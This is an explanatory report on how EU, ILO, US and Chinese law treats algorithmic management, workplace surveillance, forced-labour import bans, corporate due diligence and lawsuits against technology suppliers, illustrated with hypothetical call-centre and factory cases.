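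In a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 90% of American managers worked at firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. The average in the European countries surveyed was 79%, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*. The gap is far wider for discipline. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that 67% of American firms use software to sanction workers, against 4% in Europe. Stan attributes this difference to the law, though stronger unions may also explain part of it.

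### Data protection law

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, applies whether or not an employer's software is AI. Under Article 22, nobody should be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators consider that workers are seldom free to refuse. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the worker can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision.

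The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing, so if software recommends a dismissal and a manager clicks "approve", the employer can argue that a person decided. Regulators expect that person to have the authority and competence to change the result, but a worker can rarely tell how carefully the manager reviewed the recommendation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the employer's argument harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a productivity score, but the case was about loans.

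The GDPR also does little about the pace of work. Aloisi and De Stefano point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets and unfair schedules. The French ruling on Amazon fits this criticism, since the court accepted the company's idle-time alerts and objected only to how long Amazon kept the data.

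### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website at a customer's request. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect self-employed people.

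Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process certain data:

- a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- private conversations, including those with workers' representatives;
- anything collected while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- data used to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union;
- data used to infer union membership and other sensitive characteristics;
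- biometric data used to identify someone by searching a database.

The ban on prediction would rule out much of the profiling that Pandya and Storm feared in Britain, but only on platforms.

Platforms must tell workers which systems monitor them and which make or support decisions, along with the main criteria those decisions use and how much weight each has. They must do this by the worker's first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. At least every two years, they must also evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers.

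Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, or to do something equally harmful. Workers can ask the platform to explain any decision that a system makes or supports, and to review it. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. Reviews would matter a good deal if errors are as common elsewhere as in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated them, and that the platforms later cleared nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed.

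For employed platform workers, the directive adds health and safety rules to its privacy rules. Platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to safety and mental health, and may not use the systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. These rules come closer than the GDPR to regulating the pace of work, though courts have yet to decide how much pressure is undue.

Rankings can reduce people's work without any obvious decision for them to challenge. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Taskrabbit who stay registered for months while invitations from clients dry up, though nobody has suspended them. To ask for a review, these workers would first need to know that their ranking had changed, and why.

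EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive generally creates no duties for private companies until a country passes its own law, so a rider in Berlin cannot yet rely on it against a delivery app. Regulators can still fine platforms under older laws. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

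### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates the safety of machines or toys. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. For example, a call centre may not use AI to detect irritation in an agent's voice, but the ban does not cover software that looks for it in her typed messages.

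The act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market, which here is usually the software vendor. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documents, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system complies before selling it.

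The employer, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, keep the logs for at least six months and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. Workers can ask the employer to explain decisions based on the system's output that seriously affect them. An employer who sets a general chatbot to rank staff becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties as well.

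The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, until 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. The ban on inferring emotions remains in force.

Much workplace software will stay outside the act even then, because its definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. Most of the tools in the OECD survey are not AI, according to Stan. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl argues more broadly that a law modelled on product safety gives individual workers no meaningful rights. The right to have a decision explained is a partial exception, but it does not oblige the employer to change that decision.

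### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission has promised to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act, but had not published a proposal by early December 2026. In a December 2025 resolution, Parliament had asked for a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces. In reply, the Commission again committed to responding with a legislative act after consulting employers and unions, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*.

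The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), published in July, sets out what the law might cover. On algorithmic management, the aims are to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The Commission is also considering better transparency and clearer liability to address exploitation in subcontracting chains. These measures might do more for agency workers than a right to an explanation, since several firms can share control over their work pace, pay and housing.

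The consultation closed on 28 September. In August it was still unclear whether the proposal would be one directive or several laws (Angene, 2026, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*). At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Even if it does, Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, and countries would probably then have some years to apply it.

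### The ILO convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty to set binding standards for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among the countries that voted against it and the United Kingdom among those that abstained. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and enters into force a year after the second ratification, so it cannot bind any country before mid-2027.

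Three articles of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deal with automated systems. Article 13 requires countries to make platforms tell workers, before they start, about systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions, and how those systems affect their working conditions or access to work. Article 14 calls for "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work, which include freedom from forced labour.

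Article 15 of the convention entitles workers to a written explanation, on request, of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. The right to a review is narrower and covers only non-payment, suspended or deactivated accounts, and termination. If software cuts a rider's schedule from five evenings to two, she can therefore ask why, but the convention does not entitle her to a review.

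Critics say the disclosure duty covers too little. Bot Populi, a site on digital policy, notes that platforms need not reveal what their systems are meant to achieve, what categories of data they use or how much humans are involved. The ILO had planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

The convention covers work that most platform laws leave out, including online content moderation and data labelling. It also requires countries to prevent abuses of migrants when platforms recruit and engage them, as well as during the work. This could help workers who owe money to recruiters.

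### California's two bills

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, the bill covered wages, hours, schedules, task assignments and productivity requirements as well as discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would impose notification duties even on businesses using harmless tools.

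State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in February 2026, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. McNerney's office called it the first law of its kind in the country. Employers must comply from 1 July 2027. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), they may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The employer must then tell the worker that it used the system, and must describe the worker's own data on request.

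The law covers more software than the EU's AI Act because it includes systems that produce scores using statistics or data analytics. It also bans employers from using such a system to predict that a worker will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it. Labour contractors count as employers, including those who recruit foreign workers, so the ban applies to some of the firms best placed to exploit migrants.

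The corroboration rule is weaker than it sounds because the reviewer may rely on the same data that the system used. If a faulty scanner missed half a worker's scans, checking the score against the scanner log would not reveal the error. The commentary *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) compares the rule with Amazon's position in 2018, when an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. A manager who sees only the score has little reason to override it.

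Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can seek damages in court. Workers can complain to the commissioner, but the law gives them no right to sue. Once there is proof that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because people outside the firm usually have no access to the software.

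Newsom signed AB 1883 at the same time, which bans workplace surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. The state's earlier law on warehouse quotas remains in force. In Congress, a 2023 bill called the No Robot Bosses Act lapsed without becoming law.

### A ranking that cuts shifts

Suppose a call centre employs 200 agents. It buys a product that grades their conversations with an AI developer's language model, ranks the agents every hour, and each week removes one shift from the ten with the lowest average rank. Even if every agent improves, ten will still lose a shift. In the EU, once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the companies would have these duties:

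| Company | Duties in the EU | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Document the model's abilities and limits for vendors; give the vendor the information it needs to comply | Find out whether anyone's hours depend on the model's answers |
| Software vendor | Meet the AI Act's provider duties; handle personal data only as the employer instructs | Check how a particular customer uses the ranking, unless reports of harm reach it |
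| Employer | Justify its use of the data under the GDPR; offer human intervention if the cut is fully automatic; inform workers and oversee the system | Drop the ranking, or guarantee a minimum number of shifts |

The employer carries most of the immediate responsibility. Losing one shift in five would cut an agent's pay by 20%, which is probably a "similarly significant" effect under Article 22 of the GDPR. If nobody checks the cuts, the employer would have to show that automating them is necessary for the employment contract. That seems unlikely, since a supervisor could draw up the rota. The employer could try to avoid Article 22 by having a supervisor approve the list. Spending ten minutes on each of the ten cuts would take the supervisor 100 minutes a week, but approving the whole list takes seconds, so the employer saves money by keeping the review as superficial as possible.

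The vendor must warn the employer about foreseeable errors, such as lower grades for agents with certain accents. It must also monitor the product's performance after sale, but the act does not require it to check whether the agents are free to resign. If the vendor replaced the language model with a count of completed calls and a fixed cut-off, the agents would still lose their shifts, but the product would probably no longer be AI under the act, and the vendor would have no duties under it.

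A developer's duties mostly concern what it tells the vendor. Under the GDPR, the developer may also have to protect personal data in the conversations it receives, but it would be acting on someone else's instructions. It would have no such duty if the vendor ran an open model on its own machines.

The Platform Work Directive would not apply, because the call centre is not a platform. If a delivery app used the same product, its riders could demand an explanation and a review, and employed riders could also argue that hourly ranking puts undue pressure on them. The ILO convention would give riders a right to an explanation but not to a review.

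In California, the result depends on whether cutting a shift counts as discipline, which SB 947 does not define. An agent could argue that losing work because of a low score is a punishment, while the employer would call it scheduling. If the agent is right and nobody corroborated the cuts, the penalty for ten cuts would be $5,000 a week. If the employer is right, the law's rules on human review do not apply. SB 7 would have avoided this dispute because it named schedules.

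None of these rules on algorithms requires anyone to ask what else a worker would lose by resigning. If an agency controls its agents' visas or housing, the same ranking could be part of forced labour, and the vendor's risk assessment and the supervisor's review might not reveal it.

### Employers' objections and collective bargaining

European employers generally oppose another law. BusinessEurope (2026), the main employers' federation, argues in its reply to the Quality Jobs Act consultation that good jobs result from competitiveness. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, takes a similar position in *Quality Jobs Act* (2026) and wants the EU to streamline its rules first. At the ILO, employers' representatives called for more flexible and less prescriptive standards.

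The complaint about overlap is partly justified. In the example, the call centre might have to assess the same product under both the GDPR and the Quality Jobs Act, and also follow the AI Act's instructions. A single assessment that satisfied every law would save effort without weakening protection. But streamlining does not help where no specific duty exists, as with fixed-rule rankings in ordinary workplaces.

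Employers can also point out that managers, not software, still make most decisions. EPRS (2025), a European Parliament study, also says that most current tools assist managers, but that the tools often make work more intense despite this oversight. Managers have doubts too. Nearly two-thirds of those who used such tools told the OECD that they had at least one concern about the tools' trustworthiness.

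Unions want workers to have a say before an employer installs a system. A right to an explanation helps one person after the harm is done, whereas a collective agreement could ban hourly ranking, guarantee minimum hours or give a union access to the logs. In the earlier inequality, f is the chance that the software punishes someone who complied, and a union that checks the logs for faults lowers it. Individual workers could also check the logs, but they would need the data and would risk annoying their manager.

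Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, so bargaining should cover whether to introduce the system and how to design it. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the technology's productivity gains.

The published account of the experiment is brief and omits the size of the gains. Three firms are also a small base for a general conclusion. German law gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff, a say over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Managers and workers there may be used to negotiating about software, so consultation might achieve less in countries where such negotiation is less common.

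According to Adams-Prassl, the British telecommunications company BT involved its engineers in designing an algorithm that assigns repair jobs. The company got the savings it had hoped for, and the engineers kept some influence over their schedules. This is a single case, and it may have attracted attention because it went well.

Bargaining can also weaken legal protection. California's SB 947 lets a union waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this to win better terms than the law offers, but a weak one might give up the law's protection and get very little in return.

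Some workers have no union to bargain for them. Independent trade unions are illegal in Saudi Arabia, where the Nepali packers worked to Amazon's targets. The packers also had debts and needed exit papers from the supply companies, so a right to discuss the software would have been little use unless they could first leave safely.

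## Forced-labour import bans and due diligence laws

Forced-labour laws consider whether a worker can leave, which rules on algorithmic management seldom do. Legislators mostly had goods such as cotton in mind when they wrote the forced-labour laws. Import and market bans let officials stop a product at the border or take it off sale if someone made it under forced labour. Due diligence laws require companies to look for human rights harm connected with their business and deal with it. Both kinds of law can affect a factory that uses software to coerce its workers, but they rarely affect the company that sold the software.

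### The American import bans

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bars imports of goods made wholly or partly by forced, convict or indentured labour. Its definition of forced labour closely follows the ILO's. If US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has information that reasonably indicates forced labour, it can issue a withhold release order and detain a producer's goods at the port. The importer must then send the goods elsewhere or show that they were made without forced labour. CBP issued two such orders in 2024, five in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026, on goods including coffee and copper, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). CBP also modified an order on palm oil after finding that the producer had dealt with the problem.

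Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, US Customs and Border Protection presumes that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on the act's Entity List. To get detained goods released, an importer must show that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that they were made without forced labour. The Biden administration added 144 companies to the list, according to JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*. The Trump administration at first added none, then added 43 on 3 August 2026.

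In fiscal year 2025, CBP stopped about 7,325 shipments under the act, over 50% more than the year before, and eventually released about 6.5% of them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Holland & Knight gives much higher figures of 17,651 shipments detained and 10,959 refused entry, but these also cover the first seven months of fiscal 2026. Much of the difference may arise because CBP now counts each import transaction as a separate shipment (CBP, 2026).

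The value of the goods CBP stopped fell 88%, from about $1.58 billion in 2023 to $183 million in 2025. Some importers may have dropped their Xinjiang suppliers, and others may have sent suspect goods to countries without a ban. CBP has also turned to cheaper items such as car castings. Democratic lawmakers say the administration has let the law languish. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that enforcement dipped sharply in April and May 2025 but has spread well beyond solar panels, clothing and tomatoes. These figures don't count workers, so they cannot show whether anyone in Xinjiang became freer to refuse a job.

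Under the presumption, CBP officials only need to connect goods to Xinjiang or to a listed company. They do not have to find out how the region's early-warning system works or whether an alert sent a particular person to a factory.

### The EU ban

The European Union's Forced Labour Regulation applies from 14 December 2027. It forbids companies to sell products made with forced labour in the EU or to export them from it. The ban covers all sectors and companies of any size, and it applies to goods made inside the EU as well as imports. There is no presumption against any region, so the authorities must prove their case. An investigation has four stages:

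1. Anyone can submit evidence through an online portal. The European Commission deals with suspected forced labour outside the EU, and national authorities deal with cases inside it.
2. The authority normally asks the companies what they have done about the risk. They have 30 working days to reply, and the authority has another 30 to decide whether there is a "substantiated concern".
3. If there is, the authority opens an investigation. It can demand documents within 30 to 60 working days and interview people who agree to talk. It should try to finish within nine months.
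4. If it finds a violation, it bans the product and orders the companies to withdraw and dispose of it. They have at least 30 working days to comply, or ten for perishable goods.

Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) explains that companies face fines only if they defy a decision banning a product, and that the decision binds every business selling that product. Switching suppliers does not lift the ban, because the regulation treats the new supplier's goods as a different product. But the company can sell those goods instead, which makes it easy to leave the original workers behind. Under the regulation, authorities should consider this risk and support companies in ending the forced labour.

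The Commission can inspect a factory abroad only if the companies consent and the government there raises no objection. That makes inspections in Xinjiang very unlikely. However, if a company or a public authority withholds information without a valid reason, the Commission can base its decision on other available facts. Under the Commission's guidelines, non-cooperation counts as evidence alongside other facts but does not prove a violation on its own.

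The Commission published those guidelines in June 2026. In the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *Joint civil society and trade union letter on the Forced Labour Portal* (2026), a group of unions and campaigners welcomed the guidelines' definition of forced labour. A public database of risky regions and products was due the same month, but the Commission was still working on it when Linklaters wrote.

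The ban covers only products. Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) reports that the guidelines define products broadly, including farm produce and minerals as well as manufactured goods. Services fall outside the ban, and Chambers' *From guidance to enforcement* lists warehousing as one. Forced labour in a warehouse would not make the goods stored there illegal, and the ban would not reach scam compounds, which sell no goods. Access to a chatbot over the internet also looks like a service. A downloadable model or a pair of smart glasses is harder to classify, and the Commission would have to decide whether labelling training data counts as part of making either one.

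### Due diligence laws

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760*, usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment, prevent or end it, and in some cases compensate those affected. The harms it covers include forced labour (as Convention No. 29 defines it), arbitrary interference with privacy, and unjust working conditions.

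The EU narrowed the directive in February 2026, before any company had to comply:

| | Original directive | Since the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |

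The figures for EU companies before and after the change come from the professional body Accountancy Europe (2026). The directive covers a company only if it meets the test two years running. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

A company first uses information it can reasonably get to identify where harm is most likely and most severe, then examines those areas closely. It may question a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the information another way. If it finds a problem, it may have to obtain promises in contracts, change its own purchasing practices or help a small supplier pay for improvements. As a last resort, it must suspend the relationship where the contract allows, unless suspending it would plainly do more harm. Regulators will be able to fine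 a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The 2026 changes also removed an EU-wide rule on when companies are liable to victims, so liability now depends on each country's law. Where national law makes a company liable, victims are entitled to full compensation, and a court can order the company to hand over evidence if the claim is plausible.

France and Germany already have due diligence laws. France's duty-of-vigilance law of 2017 covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. These companies must plan for risks from their own activities and subsidiaries, and from suppliers and subcontractors they deal with regularly. Germany's supply chain law, in force since 2023, now applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. It covers a company's own business and its direct suppliers, and indirect suppliers only when there are concrete signs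 of abuse.

### Does selling the software count?

Whether the directive covers data labellers depends mostly on its definition of a company's "chain of activities". The upstream part of the definition is wide, covering business partners' work on producing the company's goods or providing its services, including the "development of the product or the service". An AI developer large enough to fall under the directive would therefore have to check on the people who label its data, even if an outsourcing firm employs them.

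Downstream, the definition covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product, and only when partners do this "for the company or on behalf of the company". The chain therefore includes a warehouse that stores scanners for their vendor, but not an employer that buys the scanners and uses them to punish workers, because the employer acts for itself. Since the downstream part covers only products, it also leaves out a monitoring program that customers rent as an online service. Even distribution, transport and storage are excluded if the product is subject to export controls and the authorities have approved its export.

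A lawyer for the workers could still rely on companies' duty to assess harm from their "own operations", which for a software vendor include designing software. The directive also requires companies to change their "design and distribution practices" where necessary, and its definition of stakeholders includes people directly affected by a company's products or services. If a vendor built a feature that adds a fine to a worker's debt for each missed quota, the lawyer could argue that the vendor and the employer jointly caused the harm.

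This argument may work for a feature designed for abuse. It is much weaker for an ordinary product that a customer misuses, because accepting it there would make the narrow downstream definition almost pointless. Campaigners understood this limit during the final negotiations, when Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* repeated the organisation's request for the law to cover the full value chain. No court has interpreted the definition yet.

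One reason for the limit is that a company that sells spreadsheet software cannot find out what millions of customers do with it. Another is that investigating customers would intrude on their privacy. But a vendor of monitoring software often stays connected to the customer through accounts, updates and stored records, whereas a cotton merchant cannot follow the cloth after selling it. The vendor may know that a site has 800 workers and fines half of them every week, and it can switch the service off.

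The Commission must review the directive by July 2031, including whether to revise the definition of "chain of activities". Until then, member states may adopt rules for specific products, services or situations, so a country could regulate monitoring software without waiting for the EU. Under the French law, claimants could also argue that harm from selling a product arises from the company's own activities.

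### What the UN and OECD expect

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do reach customers. They distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved in harm:

- It causes the harm through its own activities, as an employer does by confiscating passports.
- It contributes to harm that someone else also causes, for instance by advising the employer to fine slow workers.
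- It does neither, but the harm is directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship.

A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help provide a remedy. A company whose product is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce it, but need not provide a remedy. The directive similarly distinguishes between harm a company causes alone, harm it causes jointly, and harm caused only by a partner, and requires remediation in the first two cases. The main difference is that a partner's conduct counts only if the partner is in the "chain of activities".

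In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office said that a company linked to a continuing harm may come to be contributing to it if the company knows of the harm and takes no reasonable steps over time. By this reasoning, a vendor that ignores repeated reports about one factory is in a worse position than a vendor that never heard of the problem, provided that the second vendor had looked for problems. Without that condition, vendors would have a reason to remain ignorant.

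The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies use the same three categories. A 2023 update extended their recommendations to the development, sale, licensing and use of technology. The OECD has also worked on due diligence guidance for AI, and the UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Governments that follow the OECD guidelines must run offices that hear complaints and offer mediation, but these offices cannot order a company to attend or pay. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract incorporates them.

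### One factory under each law

Suppose a clothing factory outside China employs 800 migrants. Its recruitment agency holds their passports, and each worker owes the agency $2,000. A tablet at each sewing machine counts finished pieces, and a camera system uses AI to flag people who stop. An AI developer's language model turns the data into a daily report for supervisors. The factory fines workers $1 for each hour below quota and adds the fines to their debt. A worker who falls below quota for four hours a day over 26 working days owes another $104 that month, so her debt grows even if she repays $100.

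The debt and the missing passports make this forced labour, and the software helps enforce it. A European brand with 20,000 employees and €5 billion in turnover sells the shirts in Europe and the United States. The software vendor has 60 employees.

| Law or standard | Effect on the shirts and the brand | Duty of the vendor and AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 307 | CBP can hold the shirts at the port if it has good information | None |
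| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Applies only if cotton or another input comes from Xinjiang or a listed company | None |
| EU Forced Labour Regulation, from December 2027 | The Commission can ban the shirts and order the brand to withdraw them | None, though the Commission can ask them for information |
| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | The brand must investigate and use its influence on the factory; the maximum fine is €150 million | Probably none for how the factory uses the software |
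| UN and OECD standards | The brand should act, and help with a remedy if its prices or deadlines drove the quotas | Look for such harm and try to stop it; help with a remedy if they contributed |

The laws can still affect the vendor indirectly. To keep its orders, the factory may have to return the passports, cancel the debts and switch off the fines. The brand could also treat the vendor as one of its own indirect partners, since monitoring the sewing is arguably an activity related to producing the shirts. It could then ask the vendor to disable fines for every factory that supplies the brand. The vendor would be upstream of the brand, though it has no duty downstream towards the sewing workers.

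This works only because the factory makes something that a large company sells. If a scam compound used the same software, there would be no brand to pressure. A domestic call centre serving small local firms would probably fall outside both the bans and the directive.

### Goods that go elsewhere

A ban in one market can divert goods to another. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, a campaign group, reached this conclusion in a June 2026 report on Australia and Japan. In *Uyghur Forced Labor May Be Distributed Across Global South Supply Chains* (2026), the China Global South Project summarises the report as finding that enforcement is redistributing the risk of forced labour in supply chains rather than eliminating it.

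Suppose the clothing factory sells 40% of its shirts to the United States and CBP detains them. If buyers elsewhere will take those shirts at a 10% discount, the factory loses 4% of its revenue, which may be cheaper than giving up the debts. It could also keep a separate production line of free workers for strict markets and sell its other shirts in markets that don't check for forced labour. The discount should grow as more large markets adopt bans, which is one reason to expect more from the EU and American bans together than from either alone.

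### China's two decrees

Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) describes two decrees that China's State Council issued in April 2026, both effective on publication. Decree 834, published on 7 April, covers supply chain security, and Decree 835, published on 13 April, covers foreign laws that reach into China. Both provide for countermeasures against foreign restrictions, and Decree 835 adds to existing powers to retaliate against companies that carry out those restrictions. According to Roberts, Zhang and Ke's *China new rules on supply chain security* (2026), the authorities soon used the new rules against a European Commission investigation into subsidies.

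Article 13 of Decree 834 concerns people who collect information about supply chains inside China. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026), a joint statement by human rights groups, says the decrees restrict such investigations unless the state approves them first. But as translated in Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts to Protect Its Supply Chains*, the article penalises only inquiries that break Chinese laws, regulations or "relevant national decrees".

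Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. CTILS's *Provisions of the State Council on the Security of Industrial and Supply* calls it a linking clause that only refers back to existing bans, such as those in the laws on state secrets and data security. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, describes it as a direct counter to labour audits that foreign rules require but that violate Chinese law, and cites an American data firm that China penalised in 2023 for allegedly collecting sensitive information about Xinjiang. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* finds it unclear whether routine compliance checks are at risk.

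Even on the mildest reading, the wording is vague enough to frighten a supplier or an auditor. In June, China's commerce ministry added 22 articles of procedure for its own supply-chain investigations, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Issues, Implements Rules for Industrial, Supply Chain Security Investigations* (2026). A brand that asks a Chinese factory about labour transfers must now consider what might happen to the employee who answers.

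The decrees affect the three main laws differently. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a lack of answers hurts the importer, because the presumption of forced labour stands unless the importer disproves it. Under the EU ban, the Commission could decide a case on other facts, but a company might argue that Chinese law gave it a "valid justification" for refusing to answer, and no decision has settled whether it does. The decrees weaken the due diligence directive most, because it depends on companies being able to ask questions. According to the Commission's guidelines for the EU ban, leaving may be the only workable option where a state imposes the labour.

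### Audits and monitoring records

Companies usually check suppliers by paying for an audit. The due diligence directive allows this and requires auditors to be independent, but a company that relies on an audit may still be liable under national law. In 2023 a UN committee urged China to give independent auditors the legal grounds and resources to investigate forced labour.

An auditor who visits the clothing factory might see clean workrooms, correct payslips and no injuries, but miss the debts, which are in the agency's books. The monitoring software can also show a supervisor who talked to the auditor and for how long, because the tablet records a 20-minute conversation as 20 minutes without a finished piece. The directive requires companies to protect the people they consult from retaliation. In this factory, that would mean interviewing workers away from the site and outside working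 hours, or switching off the tracking for everyone.

The same records could help prove a case. Piece counts and fines could confirm a worker's account of her quota and show that 800 people faced the same rule. In Xinjiang, official figures showing how few transferred workers left their jobs have already served as such evidence.

Logs do not record why workers stay, so investigators would still need testimony or the agency's accounts. Even unedited records can mislead. For example, a list of workers who pressed a button to choose overtime may not show whether they were free to refuse.

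The length of an EU investigation is another obstacle. The first phase can take 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, and the main investigation may last nine months more. Limits on how long employers may keep detailed records, such as the one the French court applied to Amazon, protect workers but could also mean that evidence of coercion is deleted in that time. The authority could address this by ordering the factory to preserve its records at the start and having someone other than the employer hold them.

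If the software vendor stores the data on its own servers, it may have a copy that the factory cannot change. The Commission can ask anyone connected with the product for information and interview people who consent, so a vendor could be a useful witness even if it had no duty to prevent the coercion. Its contract with the factory and data protection law might limit what it could hand over. An employee of the vendor who noticed the fines could also report them through the EU portal, and the regulation extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who do so.

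## Lawsuits against technology suppliers

Import bans and due diligence laws mostly rely on officials or large buyers to act, but victims can also sue the company that supplied their abuser. Three recent American cases have had different results. Salesforce must answer a claim by a girl whom traffickers advertised on the website of one of its customers. Five technology companies defeated a claim over child labour in cobalt mines. Cisco won in the Supreme Court against people who said its surveillance system had helped Chinese police to find them. No court has found that any of these companies did what the plaintiffs allege, because the judges in each case assumed that the plaintiffs' account was true and decided only whether the law allowed the claim.

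### Salesforce and Backpage

In 2016 a 13-year-old girl, identified in court papers as G.G., ran away from home. Traffickers advertised her for sex on Backpage, a classified advertising website. Her mother found her photographs on the site, but Backpage did not remove the advertisement. In April 2018 the US government shut the site down, and Backpage pleaded guilty to human trafficking in Texas. G.G. and her mother sued Salesforce, which had sold customer-management software to Backpage.

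The fullest version of their allegations is in the Northern District of Illinois' *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2026). Backpage signed its first contract with Salesforce in November 2013, through a shell company, for 56 licences. Over the next five years Salesforce staff regularly helped it customise the software, sometimes by working inside its confidential account, and suggested marketing tools to keep up with its growth. Between 2015 and 2017 they also helped it set up a separate account in the Netherlands and move data there, allegedly to evade American law enforcement. In March 2018, about two weeks before the shutdown, a Salesforce account executive offered help as Backpage planned its response to a new anti-trafficking law.

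### The venture and knowledge tests

Section 1595 of Title 18 of the US Code lets trafficking victims sue for damages. Since 2008 they have been able to sue people other than the trafficker, if those people knowingly benefited from "participation in a venture" that they knew or should have known had broken the trafficking laws. The claim has four elements, according to the Seventh Circuit's *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2023), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers Illinois:

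1. A venture broke the trafficking laws.
2. The defendant knew or should have known this.
3. The defendant participated in the venture.
4. The defendant knowingly benefited from participating.

The same laws prohibit forced labour, so workers coerced by an employer can also use Section 1595. The venture does not have to be a criminal enterprise. In G.G.'s case the venture was Backpage's business and its growth, so a factory that makes legitimate goods could also qualify.

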